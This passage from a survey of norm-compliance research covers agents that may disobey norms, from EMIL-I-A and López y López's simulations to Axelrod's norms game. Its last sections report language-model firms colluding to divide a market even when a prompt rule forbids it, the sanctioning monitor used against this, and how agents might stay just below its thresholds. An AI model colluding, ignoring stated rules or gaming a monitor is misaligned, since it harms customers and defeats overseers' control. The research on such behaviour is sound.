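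The simulation assumes that every action succeeds. An auction agent that orders a transfer on the third day would count the payment norm as fulfilled, even if its bank delayed the transfer. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave uncertainty about the effects of actions to future work.

A related design lets the agent weigh whole sets of norms as it works through a plan. *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, uses the example of building a refugee camp. The norms restrict how an agent carries out an action, such as where it may clear land, and an action can bring new norms into force. The agent predicts the consequences of obeying or violating different combinations of norms and chooses the combination with the highest utility. The buyer of two lots needed this kind of comparison when it could afford only one.

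Permissions in this model are exceptions that an agent can use at some risk to its standing. Suppose an obligation keeps the site within 30 kilometres, and a permission extends the limit to 40. An agent that builds at 35 kilometres violates nothing, but it may lose some of the society's trust by relying on the permission. The permission therefore gives the agent a third option between full compliance and violation, and the agent decides whether to risk that loss of trust.

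All these designs let an agent move to a new society without new plans. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of electronic marketplaces that differ in how quickly buyers must pay. The agent keeps its goals and plan library, reads the new norms and ranks its options again.

However, firms in an open society need not use such a design. In *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco develops agents that deliberate about norms in uncertain environments, and also adds control mechanisms to the platform that runs them.

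### Norms that an agent follows without calculating

The agents described so far reconsider a norm each time it applies, but people often do not. Someone who has paid every bill for years may pay the next one without thinking about the penalty. Researchers call this internalisation, the process by which an agent comes to follow a norm as an end in itself rather than to gain rewards or avoid punishment.

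Agents can internalise a norm to different depths. A person may keep to a vegetarian diet because she accepts a moral rule, then come to dislike the taste of meat and no longer need the rule. At the deepest level, compliance is automatic, as when a driver brakes at a red light without deciding to. EMIL-I-A, an agent architecture that grew out of work on how norms emerge and spread, models the first step, in which compliance stops depending on punishment.

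At first, an EMIL-I-A agent estimates the probability of punishment from its own experience and from what it observes, and it violates the norm if that probability is below the risk it is willing to take. It also tracks the norm's salience, or how prominent the norm seems in the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compliance and punishment raise the salience, and unpunished violations lower it.

The cues have different weights. An unpunished violation counts for 0.66, twice as much as an observed act of compliance. A punishment counts for 0.33 if it only harms the offender, but for 0.99 if it comes with a message that they have broken a norm. An auction house that suspends a bidder and explains why would therefore strengthen the payment norm more than one that removes a bidder without explanation.

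The agent internalises a norm when the norm's salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision about it ten times in a row. From then on it complies without comparing costs and benefits. It continues to track the norm's salience and abandons the norm if the salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient. It can also set an internalised norm aside in an emergency, like a driver who stops at a green light to let an ambulance through.

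The architecture's developers tested it in a simulated market of 50 agents that could share services. Sharing kept an agent busy for a while, so a purely self-interested agent did best by taking services and providing none. One norm required agents always to share, and another required them to share only if they could still offer high quality. When the developers changed how many clients a service could handle or what quality the clients needed, the EMIL-I-A agents gave up one norm and internalised the other.

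The developers also mixed these agents with others that learned only from their own payoffs. The share of successful exchanges rose with the proportion of EMIL-I-A agents. Internalisation alone cannot be credited with that result, because the payoff learners never punished offenders, since punishing lowered their payoffs, whereas the EMIL-I-A agents punished even when it lowered theirs. Some of the extra cooperation may have come from this enforcement of the norms.

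Whether an agent that has internalised a norm is still autonomous depends on what can make it reconsider the norm. There is a good case that it is still autonomous, because nobody forced the norm on it and it stopped calculating only after its own calculations had led to the same decision ten times. Saving that effort is useful, and the agent can still drop the norm later.

But the agent reconsiders only when the norm loses its standing in the group or an emergency arises, not when its own goals change. Suppose a bidder has internalised the payment norm and then learns that its largest customer has defaulted. The importance of keeping its cash rises from 5 to 9, but the other bidders go on paying and the salience of the norm stays high. The bidder pays, although it would have refused if it had compared its goals again.

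If an autonomous agent is one that decides by its own motivations, this bidder loses its autonomy over the payment norm for as long as the norm remains internalised. It keeps its autonomy over everything else, including which lots to buy. A programmer could avoid the loss by having the agent resume calculating whenever the importance of an affected goal changes by more than a set amount. The agent would then pay out of habit in ordinary weeks and decide for itself when its circumstances change.

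## Experiments with agents that may disobey

When agents are free to break norms, their decisions affect one another, and the combined result is hard to work out on paper. In 2002, Luck and colleagues used simulations to study how compliance affects individual agents and whole societies. Their paper had six strategies: social, rebellious, fearful, greedy, pressured and opportunistic. López y López added the three influenced strategies in her thesis but left them out of its experiments, along with the fearful and greedy ones. She compared the four types of agent she considered most common in related work. Social agents obey every norm, rebellious agents obey none, and selfish agents obey only when a punishment or reward matters enough to their goals. Social-selfish agents are selfish only about norms that conflict with their goals and obey all the others.

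### How the simulation works

López y López built a test program that starts with ten goals and gives each a random importance between 0 and 1. Each goal is also the normative goal of one norm, so there are ten norms. The program picks the punishments and rewards for each norm at random from the same ten goals and lists the goals that conflict with one another.

Each step of the simulation then runs as follows:

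1. The program selects up to three current goals for each agent and a random set of norms.
2. It chooses the addressees and beneficiaries of each norm at random.
3. Each agent decides which of its norms to obey and updates its goals.
4. The program records which goals nothing has blocked and which norms the agents have obeyed.

An agent might be a buyer that owes money in one step and a seller waiting for payment in the next. The program is based on the assumption that every violation is punished and every act of compliance is rewarded.

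López y López studied ten kinds of society, four with a single type of agent and six that combine two types. She ran each combination in the proportions 25/75, 50/50 and 75/25, which makes 22 experiments. Each experiment consists of five tests of 500 steps, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the norms conflict with the agents' goals, for a total of 55,000 steps across all experiments.

### What the experiments measured

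The program calculates three scores for each type of agent:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| individual performance | the agent's satisfied goals ÷ all its goals |
| social contribution | the norms it obeyed ÷ the norms that applied to it |
| normative expectation | the norms that others fulfilled for its benefit ÷ all the norms that should have benefited it |

For example, an agent that satisfied 12 of its 20 goals, obeyed 6 of 10 norms and received 9 of 15 expected benefits would score 0.6 on each measure. The "norm effectiveness" of a society is the average social contribution of its members. López y López treats a low value as a warning that the society may collapse.

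Individual performance is a crude measure because the program counts a goal as satisfied if nothing has blocked it. A goal can be blocked by a norm the agent obeyed, a punishment it suffered or another agent's failure to comply. Rewards therefore do not raise the score.

The score also ignores how important each goal is, although selfish agents base their decisions on importance. Suppose a punishment would block a goal of importance 0.9, while compliance would block two goals of importance 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that protects its most important goal complies and satisfies one goal out of three. It would score higher by refusing, which would satisfy the two less important goals.

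### Societies with one type of agent

When all the members are alike, rebellious agents perform worst because, although they never suffer from complying with a norm, they never receive the help that others' compliance would provide. Social agents perform better than selfish ones because each can rely on all the others.

Social-selfish agents also perform better than selfish agents, and they obey more norms. A selfish agent refuses to obey a norm if it has nothing to gain or lose, even when the norm conflicts with none of its goals, like the wealthy firm that would not pay for its lot. A social-selfish agent obeys in this case, which helps some other agent without hindering its own goals. Even this limited willingness to help can benefit a society considerably.

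### Societies with two types of agent

The order changes in mixed societies, where rebellious agents always satisfy more of their goals than the other members, whether social, selfish or social-selfish. The gap between what the other members contribute and what they receive grows as the proportion of rebellious agents increases.

Social agents also do worse than selfish or social-selfish agents in the same society. Both types perform better as the proportion of social agents rises, but the social agents always give more than they get. López y López concludes that no strategy is best in every society, because a strategy's success depends on the other agents in the society.

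She attributes the rebellious agents' success to their exploitation of the others. Her program chooses beneficiaries at random, so rebellious and social agents in the same society should receive about the same amount of help. The rebellious agents' advantage must then come from avoiding the burden of obedience. In these experiments, punishment seems to have blocked fewer goals than obedience did.

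This result challenges the claim that predictable pressure secures compliance, since punishment was certain. But certain punishment deters an agent only if the agent would lose more from it than it gains from the violation, and the program picked the punishments at random. Many of them would not have affected any goal the offender had at the time, just as a suspension from bidding does not hurt a firm that will never bid again.

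The program also uses the same list of conflicts to determine which norms hinder an agent's goals and which punishments do. In the test with no conflicts, neither obedience nor punishment hinders an agent's goals, so a rebellious agent can break every norm without harm to its goals. In the later tests, the harm from obedience and the harm from punishment rise together. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a norm whose designer has chosen a sanction that would hinder most offenders' goals.

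The scores of the selfish agents are also in doubt, because López y López's formulas for them join the pressured and opportunistic conditions with "and". If her program implemented the formulas as written, these agents refused many norms that a sensible selfish agent would obey, and societies of selfish agents scored worse than they should have.

### Would exploited agents leave?

López y López suggests that exploitation would limit itself in the long run, because agents that give more than they receive would emigrate to other societies, and the agents that had exploited them would do worse.

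López y López's experiments do not test this idea, although it is plausible. Her program omits the parts of her model that deal with joining and leaving a society, so the social agents stay however badly the others treat them. No agent learns or changes its strategy either. Emigration would help only if the emigrants could find a better society and keep the rebellious agents from following them. López y López notes that her agents cannot choose between alternative societies.

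Agents may not need to leave if they can recognise cheats. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) had earlier simulated agents that complied with a norm alongside others that cheated. The compliant agents did worse than the cheats in every experiment without information exchange. They concluded that gossip about other agents' reputations may be important in making compliance competitive.

López y López's reciprocation strategy, in which an agent refuses to help those that have let it down, would have given her agents a simple version of this defence. A society of reciprocating agents with a few rebellious members would have been a valuable eleventh case. In an open society, however, reputations protect honest agents only if dishonest ones cannot return under new names.

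### Longer runs

To check that 500 steps were enough, López y López compared ten runs of 500 steps with ten of 800. In a society of social-selfish agents, average individual performance was about 0.415 in the shorter runs and 0.412 in the longer ones. In a t-test, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large was 0.145, above the usual threshold of 0.05. From this she concluded that longer runs would not change the results.

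That inference is hasty, because a test can miss a real difference. For a society of selfish and rebellious agents the value was 0.054, just above the threshold. The measurements support her conclusion better than the test does. The two averages differ by about a third of a percentage point, and the spread of the ten runs suggests the true difference is unlikely to exceed one point.

Longer runs could hardly have mattered, because the program draws new goals and norms at each step and the four types of agent ignore what happened before. Extra steps make the averages more precise, but the society cannot develop from one step to the next. Run length becomes important when agents change over time.

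### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model with agents that may disobey norms. *Simulation and NorMAS*, a survey of norm simulations by Balke, Cranefield and colleagues, cites his work as a well-known example of norms that spread by evolution, with offspring inheriting their parents' behaviour.

Axelrod's game has 20 players, each with two traits. Boldness is a player's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it will punish a violation it sees. When a player has an opportunity to break the norm, the program draws a random probability that each of the others will see it. The player breaks the norm if its boldness is higher than that probability. A violation has these effects:

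- The violator gains 3 points.
- Every other player loses 1 point.
- Each punishment costs the violator 9 points and the punisher 2.

After each generation, the players with high scores leave more offspring than those with low scores, and small random mutations alter the traits.

If the probability of being seen is 0.2 and every player has a vengefulness of 2/7, a violator can expect 19 × 0.2 × 2/7, or about 1.1, punishments. It loses nearly 10 points on average to gain 3, so bold players leave few offspring and boldness declines.

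But each punishment also takes 2 points from the punisher, and a player that never punishes gets the same protection from the norm as the others. Vengefulness therefore declines too, until violations go unpunished and boldness is an advantage again. One of Axelrod's five runs ended this way, with bold players and hardly any vengefulness. The other four ended with little boldness, two with moderate vengefulness and two with little vengefulness.

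He then added a "metanorm", under which players could also punish anyone who saw a violation and let it pass. A player who let a violation pass saved 2 points but now risked losing 9. In all five of his runs with this rule, the population ended up with low boldness and high vengefulness.

The metanorm seems to solve the problem of the idle defender without an endless chain of further defenders. It does so under the assumption that a single trait, vengefulness, determines both how often a player punishes violators and how often it punishes those who fail to punish. A player therefore cannot be strict with violators and lenient with idle defenders, although it would lose less that way. A programmer in an open society could easily write an agent that does this.

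In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's model and found that his results were fragile. They could get the opposite results by running the model for longer, slightly changing some of its parameters or replacing assumptions that Axelrod had made arbitrarily. A metanorm can sustain a norm under some conditions, but a designer cannot rely on it to do so indefinitely.

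### Obeying when nobody would punish

In Axelrod's game, compliance depends on what happens to offenders, and five of López y López's nine strategies also depend on punishments or rewards. *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) adds emotional reasons to comply. An agent's decision depends on self-interest, enforcement and internalised emotions such as shame or pride. Its "personality" is the importance it gives to each factor, and the paper compares different personalities experimentally.

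Their running example is a software assistant that plans a driver's route and recommends a speed for each stretch of road. It cannot treat every traffic rule as unbreakable, because there may be no route that both meets the driver's requirements and respects all the rules. The driver may also be willing to break some rules to arrive sooner. Asking the driver about each rule would defeat the assistant's purpose, especially since rules differ between regions. The assistant therefore has to judge for itself which rules the driver would break.

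Suppose a driver in a hurry would speed on an empty motorway but would be ashamed to speed past a school. If neither road has a camera, a calculation based only on fines and minutes saved gives the same result for both roads. An agent that also takes shame into account can recommend speeding on the motorway but not past the school.

Criado and colleagues object that only material punishments and rewards sustain compliance in López y López's model. This is not quite fair, since her social agents obey norms that have neither. But she does not explain when an agent should use the social strategy, and she lists this among the limitations of her work. She observes that people generally obey norms that benefit society, even without punishment or reward. An agent could use an emotional factor to decide which norms to obey on this basis.

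Criado and her co-authors want the assistant to decide as its user would, because the user may be liable for what it does. Simulations can show how different weights change an agent's behaviour, but only a comparison with real drivers could show which weights make it decide as they would.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

In these simulations, a programmer sets the agents' motivations as numbers. A language-model agent, in which a model trained on large amounts of text chooses the actions, has no motivations specified this way. Its designer can state a norm in the prompt, the model's written instructions, but must then observe whether the agent obeys.

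*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a norm needs sanctions to influence agents that may disobey it. Two firms, each run by a language model, compete in a market with two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total quantity rises. The firms cannot communicate directly, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. An earlier study found that language models in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm mostly making a different product.

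The researchers compared three arrangements, which they called regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the agents try to maximise profit and have no rule against collusion.
- In the constitutional regime, each agent's prompt also contains a fixed text that forbids collusion and market division.
- In the institutional regime, a monitoring program looks for signs of market division in the public data and punishes the firms responsible.

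The punishments in the institutional regime start with a warning. Fines follow, at 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The last punishment is suspension, which sets the firm's output to zero for several rounds. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour can earn credits that reduce its fines. In every round, a notice in each agent's prompt describes the firm's standing and how to improve it. The system never rewrites a firm's decision, so until it suspends a firm, it relies on enforcement rather than regimentation.

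Bracale Syrnikov and his co-authors rated each run on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). They carried out 90 runs in each regime, using three models and all three pairings of different models:

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
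| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rule made little difference overall, and its effect varied between models. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The sanctions lowered the rating in all six combinations.

The agents could disobey and often did, so the sanctions worked through actual punishment as well as threat, by making market division less profitable. The monitoring program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. On average, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round. The program suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the design with the same condition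 that applies to a bidder tempted not to pay: the expected loss from the sanction must be at least as large as the gain from the violation.

However, some of the improvement may have come from the notices rather than the fines. Agents in the institutional regime received a fresh notice every round, while those in the constitutional regime saw the same text throughout. A fourth regime, with notices but no fines, would have separated the two effects.

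The rating also measures how the firms divided production between them, not what customers paid. These can diverge, as the demand formula shows with the figures from the earlier study:

price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2

In the earlier study, each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. In the Nash equilibrium, a firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and the price is about 63. Agents often settled on roughly 80 and 5 instead, which clearly divides the market but gives a higher total quantity than the equilibrium and a lower price of 57.50. The new experiment shows that sanctions can change the behaviour they target, but a lower rating does not by itself mean that customers were better off.

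The monitoring program and the rating rely on similar measures of concentration and specialisation, so a firm that colluded in another way might escape both. Bracale Syrnikov and his co-authors acknowledge that agents could also learn to stay just below the thresholds. Their market is also far from an open society, since its two firms are permanent and cannot leave to avoid a fine.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

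In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents move between groups, which López y López's simulation did not allow. They adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and co-authors had carried out with people in 2006. Seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses a group with sanctions or a group without them, receives 20 tokens, and decides how many to put into its group's common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members.

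Members of the group with sanctions can then spend more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three away.

If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent. An agent therefore earns about 15.4 tokens more by keeping all 20 of its tokens than by contributing them. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishment, the offender loses 18 tokens, which removes this gain. If only five do so, it loses 15, and free-riding remains slightly profitable. Each agent would prefer the others to pay for the punishment, as in Axelrod's game.

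The table gives the results for the human participants and some of the models. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes anything.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
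| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.83 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 36.95 |

The human results give some support to López y López's idea about emigration. In the 2006 experiment, people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even if they had first preferred the other group. This is evidence that members will leave a society that cannot restrain free riders, at least when a better one is available and they lose nothing by moving.

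Llama and GPT-4o agents also chose the group with sanctions almost every time, but they hardly ever punished anyone. GPT-4o agents gave no measurable punishment and still contributed more than two thirds of their tokens. The sanctions therefore seem unlikely to explain this cooperation. These agents may simply have been inclined to contribute, like López y López's social agents.

The o1-mini agents resembled her rebellious ones. They contributed little and usually avoided the group with sanctions. Agents of this type do badly when they can exploit only one another, and the o1-mini agents earned about as much as if nobody had contributed anything.

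Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, often fail to sustain cooperation. But the link between more reasoning and less cooperation is not simple, since in their own data o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning it did. The high-effort agents still earned less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had with no common pool. Contributions can only raise a group's total earnings and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so heavy punishment must have caused the loss. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the offender.

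All the models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment did not help language-model agents in a public goods game. When people could pay to punish one another, their contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens. The agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

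The agents also did not retaliate as people do. Human free riders often punish the cooperators who have punished them, but the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. This suggests that being punished did not affect the agents' later decisions about others.

The sanctions in the market experiment succeeded, but there a program watched the firms, applied fixed rules and spent nothing on punishment, and each agent received notices explaining why it was losing money. In the public goods games, the agents had to decide for themselves whether to spend tokens on punishment. An auction house that admits language-model bidders would do better to use its own defender that always acts than to leave enforcement to the other bidders.
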